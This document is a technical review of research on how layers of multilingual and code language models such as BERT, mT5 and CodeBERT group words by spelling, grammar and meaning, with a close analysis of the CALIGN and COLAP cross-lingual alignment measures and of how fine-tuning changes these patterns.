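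The charts divide the number of matches for each inventory by that inventory's highest value in any layer. A curve shows where an inventory matches best, but the heights of two curves can't be compared. In BERT, for example, letter strings peak in the embedding layer, but that alone doesn't mean they outnumber all other types of cluster there.

In most of the models, matches with letter strings and suffixes were most common in the lower layers and fell with depth. Matches with part-of-speech tags, semantic tags and syntactic categories rose and peaked around layers 8 to 10. The trends were much the same with 600 clusters instead of 1,000.

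Sajjad and colleagues attribute the letter-string clusters to the way tokenizers split words. This would also explain why only 1% of clusters in cased BERT matched a suffix, compared with 25% in XLM-R. A multilingual vocabulary contains many short pieces, so the tokenizer splits English words more often. On the same text, mBERT's tokenizer produced 13% more tokens than BERT's. When more words are split, more of them share a piece, which should produce more clusters based on spelling.

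In the cased BERT model, Dalvi and colleagues found that suffix matches peaked in the lower-middle layers, while matches for other letter strings declined steadily from the embedding layer. They suggest that suffixes persist through more layers because many carry grammatical information. In RoBERTa and XLNet, however, suffix matches fell from the start.

Matches to casing rose with depth, against the lexical trend. Sajjad and colleagues found that more than 98% of the clusters matching casing consisted of named entities, such as people and places. English capitalizes names, so a cluster that forms because its members are all names will also match "title case". The lexical label is correct, but capitalization may have little to do with why the words are grouped together.

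Clusters based on position in the sentence also appear late. BERT adds position information at its embedding layer, yet Dalvi and colleagues found no clusters there that grouped words by being first in the sentence, compared with 35 at layer 12. The information was present in the embedding layer but affected the distances between vectors too little to form clusters.

No type of cluster was consistently dominant in the highest layers. Matches with grammatical categories dropped sharply in the last layers of XLNet and mBERT, while BERT kept most of them. Sajjad and colleagues think that the last layers adapt to the training task, which does not necessarily require categories that linguists recognise.

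ALBERT was the exception, with comparatively flat curves. It uses the same weights in all 12 layers, whereas the other models learn separate weights for each. This suggests that layers need their own weights to specialise. But ALBERT also differs from BERT in other ways, so a cleaner test would be to train two versions of one model, with and without shared weights.

### Why do WordNet categories decline?

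In BERT, clusters matched WordNet and LIWC categories well at the embedding layer, but the matches declined steadily after the middle layers. If higher layers group words by meaning, the matches should increase with depth instead. Dalvi and colleagues inspected some of the matching clusters from the lower layers and found groups that are semantic in the ordinary sense, such as words for family relations and words for directions in space.

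The result conflicts with the paper's summary, which describes the lower layers as lexical and the higher layers as semantic. In their discussion, Sajjad and colleagues more carefully say that the initial layers group words by both lexical and semantic similarity.

The rise in matches with semantic tags may reflect better grouping by grammatical role, without any better grouping by topic, because many of these tags are close to grammar. Of the 73 semantic tags, some name a topic, such as colour, but others mark the past tense, negation or possessive pronouns. A single tag called "concept" covers ordinary nouns such as "dog" and "person", so a cluster of animals, a cluster of tools and a cluster that mixed the two could all match it.

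Sajjad and colleagues attribute the opposite trends to whether the labels depend on context. WordNet and LIWC give a word the same label wherever it occurs, while part-of-speech and semantic tags depend on the sentence. Layer 0 does not use the sentence, so it is better suited to WordNet and LIWC labels than to the tags.

Suppose a cluster at layer 0 contains five words with ten occurrences each. Three are always nouns, while "run" and "walk" are nouns in five sentences and verbs in the other five. Only 40 of the 50 occurrences (80%) are nouns, so the cluster fails the 90% test for "noun". At layer 0, nothing in the vectors for "run" separates its noun uses from its verb uses. In a higher layer, the ten verb uses can move to another cluster, leaving 40 occurrences that are all nouns. The cluster then passes the test, although the model has sorted the words by grammar, not by topic.

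A word list does not have this problem at layer 0, because all ten occurrences of "run" have the same LIWC label and nearly identical vectors. Once context makes the vectors differ, they may cluster with words from other categories, and matches with the list decline.

This account is plausible, but Sajjad and colleagues did not test it separately. One could test it by giving each word the WordNet category that fits its sense in the sentence, so that a river bank and a savings bank get different labels. If matches with these labels rose with depth, the decline would come from the original labels ignoring context. If matches still fell, the higher layers would be grouping words less by this kind of meaning.

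### Word meaning outside context

A different type of experiment also locates the meaning of single words in the lower layers. In *Probing Pretrained Language Models for Lexical Semantics*, Vulić, Ponti and colleagues (2020) studied English, German, Russian, Finnish, Chinese and Turkish, using a separate BERT model for each language and mBERT for comparison. They used each model's activations to build one vector per word. For the layer comparison, they averaged each word's activations over up to 100 different sentences containing it.

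They then tested the vectors on tasks that depend on word meaning. For similarity, they checked whether words that people rate as similar have similar vectors. For analogies, they used vector arithmetic to complete pairs such as "king is to queen as man is to …". For translation, they learned a mapping between two languages' vectors from 5,000 word pairs, then tested whether it placed other words near their translations.

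The table gives some of their results for the single-language models. Higher is better, but each task has its own scale.

| Task | Language | Layer 0 | Best layer | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity | English | 0.503 | 0.513 (layer 1) | 0.390 |
| Similarity | Finnish | 0.445 | 0.466 (layer 1) | 0.286 |
| Analogy | English | 0.220 | 0.293 (layers 2 and 4) | 0.229 |
| Translation | English–German | 0.310 | 0.400 (layer 3) | 0.287 |
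| Translation | German–Finnish | 0.211 | 0.303 (layer 5) | 0.236 |

All the best scores came from layers 1 to 5. Combining low layers worked better than using any single layer. In another setup, where the models saw each word without a sentence, averaging the layers up to layer 6 gave a mean similarity score of 0.561, compared with 0.218 for the top six layers.

Vulić and colleagues conclude that lower layers hold more information about a word's general meaning, while higher layers are more specific to the context. They cite earlier work that found finer distinctions between a word's senses in the higher layers. Both findings can be true, because a vector that separates a river bank from a savings bank represents the meaning of one occurrence better but may represent the general meaning of "bank" less well.

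Their results also complicate the explanation from context, because the scores dropped in higher layers even though each word was averaged over 100 sentences. If those layers only scattered a word's occurrences around a stable centre, averaging should recover that centre. Instead, the centres seem to move, leaving words with similar meanings farther apart. The clustering studies use individual occurrences, so both the scatter and the movement of the centres could reduce matches with WordNet.

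The decline is not uniform, though. Layer 12 scored slightly higher than layer 0 on English analogies and German–Finnish translation. The first few blocks improved the vectors in every task, so word meaning is clearer after those blocks than at the embedding layer, even if WordNet matches are high at the embedding layer.

Vulić and colleagues also compared languages directly, with a measure called linear CKA. Take a list of translation pairs, and let X hold the vectors of the English words and Y those of their translations, with matching rows. After centring the vectors and giving them equal length, they calculated

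CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is high when the words of one language are arranged relative to each other in the same way as their translations. Rotating either set of vectors does not change it. For about 7,000 pairs per language combination, similarity was highest around layers 5 to 8, a little above the layers that did best on the meaning tasks. It was much higher for English–Russian translations than for randomly paired words, even when the two models had been trained separately.

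The multilingual model did worse than the single-language models on every task, with the largest gaps in Finnish and Turkish. Vulić and colleagues attribute this to limited capacity, since one model of the same size has to cover more than 100 languages. So the best layer may be at a different position in a multilingual model such as mT5 than in English BERT.

### Lexical patterns in deep layers of code models

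Lexical clusters also do not decline as much in every model as they do in BERT. Sharma and colleagues used k-means with 350 clusters to group activations from three models trained on computer code: CodeBERT, UniXcoder and DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite. Lexical patterns were strongest in the lower layers, as in BERT, but many remained at layer 12.

| Model | Clusters with a shared prefix | Clusters with a shared suffix |
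|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 32.9% | 30.6% |
| UniXcoder | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 26.0% | 20.6% |

Layer 12 is the last layer in CodeBERT and UniXcoder, but DeepSeek-Coder has at least 27 layers, so its layer-12 figures describe the middle of the model. In BERT, only 0.5% of layer-12 clusters had a shared suffix, but that study required 90% of the words to match, while the study of these three models required 80%.

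Code also makes lexical matches easier to get. Programs often repeat the same tokens, and Sharma and colleagues removed only those that occurred more than 15,000 times. An average cluster has fewer than 900 tokens, so a single common word could fill a whole cluster. Its members would then share a prefix and a suffix simply because they are the same word. Counting only clusters with several distinct words would show how much of the pattern remains.

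Many of the lexical clusters also had a grammatical label. At CodeBERT's layer 12, about 115 of the 350 clusters shared a prefix, and only 22 had no matching syntactic category, so at least 93 were both lexical and syntactic. Sharma and colleagues describe spelling patterns in deep layers as part of larger structures, such as groups of variable names with the same ending.

They also changed the code without changing its function and clustered it again. After they renamed the variables, the old and new clusters had an average overlap of 0.68, where 1 means identical. Reordering statements reduced the overlap to 0.53. The clusters seem to depend more on the surrounding code than on the letters in a name. But repeating k-means on unchanged code would also alter some clusters, and judging how much the renaming mattered requires knowing how many.

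When Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT to label each token's grammatical role, the share of clusters with a common suffix rose from 30.6% to 34.3%, but it fell to 9.4% when they fine-tuned the model to recognise programming languages. The share of lexical clusters in a final layer can therefore depend heavily on the task the model was last trained on.

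## Do deeper encoder layers of mT5 hold more semantic clusters?

Deeper encoder layers of mT5 probably hold more semantic clusters, but the evidence is indirect. Mousi and colleagues found that clusters in these layers more often have a translation-equivalent cluster in another language. They infer that the deeper layers hold more clusters based on meaning, and their published examples fit this. But they never counted lexical and semantic clusters in mT5, and their only count by layer covers English words in mBERT.

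### Five languages and six layers

The study covers English, German, French, Spanish and Arabic, using TED talks in which every sentence has a translation. The training sets range from 184,724 sentence pairs for Spanish and English to 234,033 for French and English, but Mousi and colleagues could cluster only part of the data because of memory limits.

At each of the six sampled layers (0, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12), the researchers ran k-means with K = 600 on each language separately. Each cluster therefore contains words from only one language, and the researchers compared languages only after clustering.

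The study's code is *multilingual-latent-concept-analysis*, from the team's employer, the Qatar Computing Research Institute (QCRI). The script that extracts activations for this comparison also uses a file of word alignments for filtering. Presumably it drops words that have no counterpart in the translated sentence. If so, the clusters consist mostly of translatable words, and matches are easier to find than in ordinary text. That would raise the scores at every layer, including the lowest.

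### A dictionary made from the talks

To decide whether a German cluster matches an English one, the researchers needed to know which words are translations of each other, so they estimated a dictionary from the talks in two steps.

The first step uses *fast_align*, a program that Dyer, Chahuneau and Smith described in 2013, to link each word to its counterpart in the translated sentence. The program starts without a dictionary and learns which words correspond from how often they appear together in paired sentences. Its documentation gives the example "neue Modelle werden erprobt", which means "new models are being tested". A good alignment links "neue" to "new", "Modelle" to "models", "werden" to both "are" and "being", and "erprobt" to "tested".

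In the second step, the Moses toolkit counts the links and turns them into a dictionary. *Word-based models*, a set of lecture slides on statistical machine translation, illustrates the counting with the German word "Haus". Out of 10,000 occurrences, 8,000 are translated as "house", 1,600 as "building", 200 as "home", 150 as "household" and 50 as "shell", because a snail's shell is also a "Haus". Dividing by the total gives "house" a probability of 0.8 and "shell" a probability of 0.005.

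Mousi and colleagues kept the ten best translations of each word because words have several meanings. They counted all ten equally, whatever their probabilities, so "shell" is as good a match for "Haus" as "house" is. Such a long list also lets in mistakes. If a word occurs only a few times in the talks, one or two wrong links are enough to put an unrelated word among its ten best translations.

### How CALIGN works

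CALIGN, short for "concept alignment", is the percentage of one language's clusters that have a translation-equivalent cluster in another language. Let Cₛ be a cluster in the first language and Cₜ a cluster in the second. T(wₛ, wₜ) equals 1 if wₜ is among the ten best translations of wₛ, and 0 otherwise. The number of words in Cₛ that have a match in Cₜ is

A = Σ_wₛ 𝕀( Σ_wₜ T(wₛ, wₜ) > 0 )

The outer sum runs over the words in Cₛ and the inner sum over the words in Cₜ. The symbol 𝕀 stands for 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't, so a word with three translations in Cₜ still counts once. Cₛ is aligned with Cₜ if

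A / |Cₛ| ≥ 0.8

where |Cₛ| is the number of word types in the cluster. A type is a distinct word, so forty occurrences of "red" are one type. CALIGN is then

100 × (clusters in the first language aligned with at least one cluster in the second) / (clusters in the first language)

Each cluster must also have more than five types, because smaller ones could match by luck. The two clusters may differ in size by at most 40%, since otherwise a small English cluster could align with a huge German one just because the German one contains a wide mix of words. Mousi and colleagues chose these values after inspecting the clusters and report the same overall patterns with other settings.

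Suppose the English side has a cluster of ten words and the German side a cluster of twelve:

| Cluster | Words with a match in the other cluster | Words without a match | Share matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | red, blue, green, yellow, black, white, brown, grey | purple, shiny | 8/10 = 0.80 |
| German | rot, roten, blau, grün, gelb, schwarz, weiß, braun, grau | hell (bright), Farbe (colour), Streifen (stripes) | 9/12 = 0.75 |

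The English cluster reaches 0.8, so it counts as aligned. The German one is below 0.8, so it doesn't count unless another English cluster fits it better. Nine German words match only eight English ones because German adjectives take endings, so both "rot" and "roten" translate as "red".

The measure therefore depends on direction, so CALIGN from English to German can differ from CALIGN from German to English. QCRI's code is also directional, using a dictionary from the first language to the second. The word links depend on direction too, since *fast_align* produces slightly different ones when the languages are swapped. The study's charts have labels such as "German–English", which don't show which language's clusters the percentages refer to.

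The formula also allows several words to match the same word. For example, an English cluster might contain "quick", "fast", "rapid", "swift", "speedy" and "purple", and a German cluster might contain "schnell" and five words for furniture. Five of the six English words can translate as "schnell", which gives 0.83, so the English cluster is aligned with a cluster that is mostly about furniture. In the other direction, only one of the six German words has a match. Requiring both directions to pass would exclude such cases, but it would also exclude pairs like the colours above.

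### Alignment rises with depth

In the base mT5 encoder, the share of aligned clusters rose with depth, to at most about 20% for German and English, or roughly 120 of 600 clusters. Mousi and colleagues report the same upward trend for the other language pairs and in mBERT and XLM-R. Fine-tuning mT5 on translation raised alignment further, especially in the higher layers.

The comparison with Arabic is the most informative of the four. English shares an alphabet and many words with French, Spanish and German, so clusters based only on spelling could align. For example, a French cluster of words ending in "-tion" would contain "information", "nation" and "situation", which are spelled the same in English. Arabic has its own script, so almost none of its words could match English ones this way. Alignment between Arabic and English also rises with depth, so shared spelling can't be the whole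 explanation.

The dictionary, talks and thresholds are the same at every layer, so mistakes in them should shift the whole curve up or down without changing its slope much. This might not hold if the clusters change with depth in some relevant way, such as in how many word types they contain.

About four in five clusters have no match even at the best layer, but many of them could still be semantic. If k-means puts twelve German colour words in one cluster but splits the English ones into two clusters of six, the size rule excludes both English clusters. A cluster with 75% of its words matched also fails, as in the example above. The share of clusters that match, about 20%, is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the encoder's upper layers is organised by meaning, and how that share changes from layer to layer is more useful than its value at any one layer.

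The six sampled layers show the shape of the rise only roughly and would miss a peak at layer 10 or 11. Such a peak is plausible because *Alignment without Transfer* (2026), which follows multilingual models through pretraining, finds that alignment between languages increases towards the later layers and then drops at the final one. That drop fits earlier evidence that models switch to a specific language close to their output. mT5's encoder may not show the same drop, since it doesn't generate text.

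*Alignment without Transfer* also shows that the tokenizer affects which layers show alignment. Some of its models used a 64,000-entry vocabulary built for five languages, and others used one of the same size built for 419. The five-language vocabulary led to higher alignment in the early and middle layers. This difference was present after 2 to 5 billion tokens of training and persisted to 30 billion.

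If these vocabularies were divided equally among their languages, each language would have about 12,800 or 150 entries. The same rough calculation gives about 2,500 entries for each of mT5's 101 languages, from a vocabulary of 250,000. A version of mT5 with a larger share for German might therefore have matching clusters at a lower layer. The depth at which clusters shift from form to meaning, if they do, may depend partly on the vocabulary.

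### The example clusters

The rise in CALIGN shows that clusters match more often, but not what they contain. Mousi and colleagues rely on examples to show the contents, with two groups from lower layers and two from higher layers for each language pair.

| Languages | Lower layers | Higher layers |
|---|---|---|
| German and English | Words ending in "-lich"; words ending in "-ly" | Colours in both languages |
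| Spanish and English | Words ending in "-ión"; words ending in "-ing" | Medical terms in both languages |
| French and English | Words ending in "-ux"; words ending in "-on" | Materials and substances in both languages |
| Arabic and English | Words ending in "-At"; words containing "er" | Time phrases in both languages |

("At" is probably a transliteration of the Arabic plural ending "-āt".)

On a poster about the study, Mousi and colleagues place the colour groups in the encoder and add matching groups in Spanish and Arabic. The paper's caption does not specify whether the colour groups come from the encoder.

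Like "-ly", the endings "-ión" and "-At" have grammatical functions, so those groups are not purely lexical. The string "er" appears in words as different as "verb" and "water", and "-on" ends both "reason" and "cotton", so these groups are better evidence that words can cluster by spelling alone.

However, these are only 16 clusters, and the base encoder alone has 18,000 (600 in each of six layers for each of five languages). The researchers also picked them to illustrate a contrast. A group of "-ly" words in a lower layer doesn't show that the layer lacks a group of colour words. Dalvi and colleagues found groups of family words and direction words in the lower layers of BERT, so similar groups would be no surprise in mT5. It would be easy to check whether the layer-12 colour words are already grouped together at layers 0 and 1. If they were, they would be a poor example of something that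 deeper layers add.

The cluster labels also call for some caution, because the researchers used GPT-3.5 to write them for this part of the study. In their earlier work on BERT, ChatGPT with the default prompt gave far more semantic labels than people did. This matters little for colours, which are easy to recognise, but more for a loose label such as "materials and substances", which could cover a fairly mixed list of nouns.

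### Do aligned clusters share a meaning?

Some of the aligned pairs that Mousi and colleagues show are clearly semantic. German and English have matching groups of words about mathematics and about studying, French and English have them for nationalities and chemical materials, and Arabic and English have them for places and spans of time.

Other aligned pairs are grammatical. One consists of German and English superlatives, and another of French and English adverbs. GPT-3.5 labelled the two halves of an Arabic–English pair "morphological variations" and "verb transformations". A Spanish–English pair got the label "assorted items", so its words have no obvious theme, even though they are translations of each other.

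At least some of these pairs come from fine-tuned models. The poster by Mousi and colleagues attributes the adverbs to a version of mT5 tuned on French–English translation, and the superlatives probably come from a German–English version. These examples show that grammatical pairs can pass the test, but they are weak evidence of how common such pairs are in the base encoder.

CALIGN tests whether the members of two clusters translate each other, but not why those members are grouped together. For example, an English cluster of "largest", "strongest" and "fastest" would align with a German cluster of "größte", "stärkste" and "schnellste", because each word has a translation in the other cluster. But size, strength and speed are different things, and the superlative form is what the words in each cluster have in common.

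A rise in CALIGN could therefore come from more semantic clusters, more grammatical clusters, or both. Sajjad and colleagues found that matches with parts of speech increased up to the upper-middle layers of BERT-type models, so grammatical clusters may explain part of the rise in mT5.

Even clusters based on spelling can come close to counting as aligned. The English words "naturally", "really" and "finally" translate into German as "natürlich", "wirklich" and "endlich", although "quickly" has no such counterpart. If seven words in a ten-word "-ly" cluster had translations in the "-lich" cluster, the share would be 0.7, and one more would make the pair count as aligned. Language-specific form and shared meaning are harder to separate in related languages than the examples suggest, which is another reason to give the Arabic results more weight.

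CALIGN also does not measure how close the two languages lie to each other. Because k-means runs on each language separately, the German colour words could sit far from the English ones and the two clusters would still align. Mousi and colleagues argue that their measure is stronger evidence than earlier tests on individual words, because a word's neighbours must correspond to its translation's neighbours. It is stronger evidence that the two languages group words alike. But two models trained separately, one on English and one on German, might also score well, since both could group colour words together without having anything in common internally. Running CALIGN on such a pair would show how much of mT5's score depends on the languages sharing a model.

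More direct measures compare the vectors across languages. According to the survey *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (2024), a common one counts how many translation pairs lie close together by cosine similarity, which is based on the angle between two vectors. The survey concludes that no available measure fully captures alignment. COLAP, the second measure in the mT5 study, comes nearer to testing closeness because it clusters several languages together.

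### The count in mBERT

Mousi and colleagues made one count of lexical and semantic clusters at each layer, covering English clusters in mBERT and treating clusters with a shared suffix as lexical. They cite it as quantitative confirmation that lower layers are more lexical and higher layers more semantic.

Using mBERT limits what the count can show about mT5. mBERT has no decoder, so its top layer has to predict missing words directly, while the top layer of mT5's encoder passes information to a decoder that produces the words. The last few layers of mBERT and mT5's encoder might well differ for this reason, and those are the layers where the semantic clusters are supposed to be.

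Counting only suffixes probably misses many lexical clusters. The mT5 examples include groups that share "er" or "ge" inside words, which a suffix count would exclude. Sajjad and colleagues found that suffixes matched up to 25% of a model's clusters, while letter strings in any position matched up to 48%. Even if suffix clusters decline with depth, many other spelling-based clusters could therefore go unmeasured.

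The number of semantic clusters counted at each layer depends on which categories are used to represent meaning, since matches with semantic tags rise with depth while matches with WordNet and LIWC fall. In mBERT, Sajjad and colleagues also matched far more clusters to semantic tags (30% at the best layer) than to LIWC themes (65 of 1,000).

Suffix counts also work unusually well in English. Arabic builds many words by fitting vowels and extra consonants around a root. "Kataba" (he wrote), "kitāb" (book) and "maktab" (office) share the root k-t-b but no suffix, so a suffix count would miss a cluster of such words. The words are also related in meaning, so labelling the cluster as either lexical or semantic would leave out the other relationship. A count for mT5 in all five languages would need to record, for every cluster, both whether the words share a root or affix and whether they are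 related in meaning.

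## How do mT5's decoder and fine-tuning change the pattern?

In the decoder of base mT5, fewer than 3% of German and English clusters align at each layer (fewer than 18 of 600), compared with up to 20% in the encoder. The finding that shared meaning rises with depth therefore applies only to the encoder.

Fine-tuning on translation raises alignment in both the encoder and the decoder. In the decoder's final layers, however, alignment drops again, and German, French, Spanish and Arabic words share almost no clusters with English words.

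### Why so few decoder clusters align

Mousi and colleagues speculate that the decoder may favour language-specific features because its main task is to generate fluent text in one language. They do not test this idea.

The idea fits a translation model better than base mT5, which was trained only to fill gaps in text. Still, filling a gap in a German sentence requires "rot" rather than "red", so the decoder has to distinguish the two. That alone wouldn't lower CALIGN, which ignores the distance between languages. The decoder must also group German words differently from their English translations for alignment to be this low.

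Word order might cause this. The decoder uses its activation at "red" to choose the next word, which in English is often a noun, as in "red wine". In German, "rot" without an ending mostly comes after the verb, as in "Das Auto ist rot", where a full stop may follow. If decoder activations reflect the next word, translations could have different neighbours. This could be tested by labelling each activation with the next word and measuring alignment again.

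The decoder's input may also matter. In pretraining, the decoder wrote only the missing words, never a whole sentence. Mousi and colleagues do not specify what text they gave it. If they used whole sentences, that input was unfamiliar to the base decoder, but translation training would have made it familiar.

### Overlap and alignment

COLAP, short for "concept overlap", is the percentage of clusters that contain a substantial share of words from at least two languages. To calculate it, the researchers mix sentences from the languages and cluster all the activations together. A cluster C overlaps if

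Σᵢ 𝕀( |C ∩ Lᵢ| / |C| ≥ 0.3 ) ≥ 2

Here Lᵢ is the set of words from language i, and 𝕀 works as in CALIGN. The sum counts the languages that supply at least 30% of the cluster. COLAP is then

100 × (overlapping clusters) / (all clusters)

A cluster of 65 German and 35 English words counts as overlapping, but one of 75 and 25 does not. If a layer's clusters did not depend on language and both languages supplied the same number of words, most clusters would be split about evenly between the two, and COLAP would be near 100%.

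The overlap formula does not account for what the words in a cluster have in common. One cluster from a lower layer of mT5's encoder mixes German and English words that contain "olog", a string found in "Technologie" and "psychology". Those two words count towards overlap even though they are not translations of each other. However, "olog" can also reflect shared meaning, since it often marks a field of study and "Biologie" does translate as "biology".

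The German and English colour clusters may show the opposite, alignment without overlap. They align, but the researchers clustered each language separately. The clusters would lack overlap only if they stayed separate when the two languages were clustered together.

| | Words are translations | Words are mostly not translations |
|---|---|---|
| Languages share a cluster | Spanish and English words for anatomy and the senses | German and English words with "olog" |
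| Languages have separate clusters | German colours and English colours, if they stay apart in mixed text | Words in "-lich" and words in "-ly" |

In the base decoder, overlap with English peaks at about 80% for French and about 25% for Arabic. In most other settings that Mousi and colleagues tested, the peak is around 50%. They attribute the differences to how closely the languages are related, but German overlaps less with English than French does, despite being more closely related to it. They suggest that differences in word order reduce German's overlap.

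Shared spelling offers a simpler explanation. English has borrowed heavily from French, and words spelled the same in both languages start from the same layer-0 vectors, so they are likely to share a cluster. German shares fewer such words with English, and Arabic shares almost none. Removing identically spelled words and recalculating COLAP would show how much of the 80% is left.

High overlap also suggests that the base decoder doesn't favour language-specific features. If it did, French and English words should separate, and they mostly don't. Together with the 3% alignment figure, the overlap suggests that the base decoder mixes languages on some basis other than meaning, though the comparison is loose because the alignment figure is for German and English.

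After translation training, overlap in the decoder falls below 20%, and below 5% in the final layers, while alignment is higher than in the base decoder. The languages separate into their own clusters, and more of those clusters correspond across languages. However, Mousi and colleagues also report that overlap increased for German after tuning, and for Arabic in the higher layers. They leave the reasons to later work.

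They found no such drop in mBERT after fine-tuning it to recognise names of people, places and organisations. That task gives "Berlin" and "London" the same label in any language, so it doesn't require the model to separate languages near its output.

### Translation from languages left out of fine-tuning

Mousi and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on French–English translation and then clustered its activations for French, German, Spanish and English. Alignment with English rose for French, as expected, but it also rose substantially for German and Spanish, which were not in the fine-tuning data.

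The tuned model could also translate from them. The table gives BLEU scores, which run from 0 to 100 and measure how many short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The four test sets are collections of TED talks.

| Translation into English | test11 | test12 | test13 | test14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base mT5, all languages | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| German, model tuned on French–English | 28.2 | 18.9 | 23.1 | 21.7 |
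| German, model tuned on German–English | 39.9 | 36.4 | 36.9 | 35.5 |
| Spanish, model tuned on French–English | 32.0 | 26.7 | 24.0 | 28.2 |
| Spanish, model tuned on Spanish–English | 43.3 | 35.9 | 44.7 | 44.5 |

Without any German in its fine-tuning data, the model reached 52% to 71% of the score of a model tuned on German, so alignment and BLEU rose together. Mousi and colleagues write in their abstract that the change in the clusters "helps in explaining" zero-shot ability. They are more careful in their limitations section, where they describe a correlation that does not establish a cause.

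The base scores add little to the argument. Base mT5 scored near 0 mainly because it had not been trained to translate, and it could have scored 0 even with perfectly aligned clusters. French–English training gave it the ability to write an English version of its input, and that ability alone might have carried over to German through the base encoder's existing alignment. The extra alignment would then be a by-product. The mBERT results have the same weakness. After tuning on German and English, mBERT's scores for recognising names rose from less than 6 to 77.9 in French and 68.0 in Spanish, but the base model had not been trained on that task either.

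Li and Murray (2023), in *Why Does Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Generation Fail?*, also studied mT5-base. They averaged the encoder's activations over each sentence and measured the cosine similarity between sentences and their translations. Fine-tuning on English data alone raised this similarity. Higher similarity went with better performance in other languages on two classification tasks, but with worse performance on three tasks that required writing text, such as summarising a German article in German.

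Their explanation depends on how often a sentence and its translation have the same correct answer, which is close to 100% of the time for part-of-speech tags and 0.13% for summaries. If a German sentence and its English translation have nearly identical activations, the decoder has little information about which language to write in and may produce English. Fine-tuning on two languages instead of one kept the similarity lower and reduced wrong-language output by 68%.

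Translation into English is like classification in this respect, because a German sentence and its French equivalent have the same correct English output. Li and Murray's account therefore predicts that alignment will help in Mousi and colleagues' test, and that the benefit would disappear if the zero-shot task required writing German.

Changing alignment directly is a stronger test. In *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026) trained XLM-R to represent translations more similarly, using four language pairs and seven combinations of training objectives. They then fine-tuned the models on English tasks and tested them in nine other languages. When they updated the whole model for the task, average accuracy rose or fell by at most four percentage points, even though similarity between languages had improved for many pairs.

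Alignment helped more with the model frozen and only a final classifier trained. In that setting, every combination that aligned whole sentences raised sentence classification accuracy by 10 to 15 points. Later training may undo the alignment or make it unnecessary, so a higher CALIGN in mT5 does not guarantee better translation. Measuring CALIGN and BLEU at many points during fine-tuning, and for more languages than German and Spanish, would at least show whether they rise together.

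### Fine-tuning in encoder-only models

Two years before the mT5 study, much of the same team examined how fine-tuning changes clusters in BERT, XLM-R and ALBERT. In *On the Transformation of Latent Space in Fine-Tuned NLP Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the models to classify sentiment, detect hate speech, or decide whether one sentence follows from another. They used agglomerative clustering to form 600 clusters at each layer before and after fine-tuning, and counted an old and a new cluster as the same if at least 95% of the words matched.

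After fine-tuning on sentiment, 52% of BERT's clusters at the embedding layer still had a match in the base model. This share fell with depth and approached zero at the top. XLM-R's share started at 46% and fell in the same way. In ALBERT, whose layers share their weights, only the first two or three layers still resembled the base model.

Fine-tuning replaced the old clusters with ones that depended on the task. In base BERT, at most 23% of a layer's clusters matched a part of speech. Sentiment tuning brought this below 5% in the final layers, while tuning on part-of-speech tagging raised it above 80%. Matches with semantic tags, averaged over all layers, also fell after sentiment tuning, from 23.5% to 17.0% in BERT and from 22.6% to 18.0% in XLM-R.

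The sentiment models instead developed clusters, absent from the base models, in which at least 95% of the word occurrences came from sentences with the same label, positive or negative. These clusters are hard to classify as lexical or semantic because they group words by the label of the sentence they came from, so even a neutral word such as "film" can belong to one. Durrani and colleagues found no comparable clusters for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, which depends on how the two sentences relate.

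They also placed single words from the most effective of these clusters in front of new sentences. In BERT, this reversed the predicted sentiment in 41% to 45% of cases. The words clearly affect the output, though a word like "terrible" might do so regardless of how the model groups it.

In mT5 too, fine-tuning changed alignment most in the higher layers, though the direction of the change differs with the task. A translation encoder benefits from representing "rot" and "rouge" similarly, since both should be translated as "red", whereas a sentiment classifier can ignore most differences between colours.

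### What happens close to the output

Alignment also dips in the last layer of the tuned mBERT and XLM-R. Mousi and colleagues attribute this to the layer adapting to its task. Fine-tuning can't be the whole reason, because mBERT has a similar dip before fine-tuning.

Pires, Schlinger and Garrette (2019), in *How multilingual is Multilingual BERT?*, took 5,000 pairs of translated sentences and averaged the activations in each sentence. They added the average shift from English to German to an English sentence's vector and checked whether the nearest German vector was the correct translation. It was correct more than half the time at all but the lowest layers, though accuracy fell in the last few. They suggest this is because predicting a hidden word takes more information about the specific language. *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022) found the same pattern with single words. It got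 its best matches in mBERT from layers 8 to 10, and points out that a model must not fill a gap with a translation of the missing word.

The dip can start much earlier under another measure, CKA. *First Align, then Predict* (Muller, Elazar and colleagues, 2021) used it to compare translated sentences in mBERT and found that similarity between English and Russian peaked at layer 5. The paper also reset pairs of layers to random weights before fine-tuning the model to parse English. Resetting layers 1 and 2 lowered the score by one point in English and by almost 16 points on average in other languages. Resetting the top two layers, 11 and 12, barely lowered the English score and raised scores in other languages by a point, so those layers contributed nothing to transfer between languages.

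There is also some evidence that the output itself causes the specialisation. *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models* (2020) reports that when a model had a larger output embedding (the table that turns final activations into words), its upper layers matched English and German better, and the match lasted to a higher layer. The last layer still always matched them less well than the one before it.

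Fine-tuning can remove the language groups from the top layer altogether if the output doesn't depend on language. In *On the Language-specificity of Multilingual BERT and the Impact of Fine-tuning*, Tanti, van der Plas and colleagues (2021) tuned mBERT on English part-of-speech tags, which are the same for every language in their data. A classifier that identified a word's language from its final activation scored 78.3 out of 100 before tuning and 0.3 afterwards. Translation training had the opposite effect on mT5's decoder, where the languages separated.

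Decoder-only models also fit this account. *Cross-Lingual Alignment for Decoder-Only Models using MoE Routers* (2026) summarises recent work reporting that languages share a representation space in the middle layers and keep some structure of their own at the start and end.

The rule that higher layers are more semantic therefore fails near an output, where clusters reflect what the model has to produce. The rule holds at the top of mT5's encoder because the encoder produces no words itself. Alignment is low throughout the base decoder, so the rule can fail well before the last layer.

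## Do other measurements of multilingual encoder-decoders agree?

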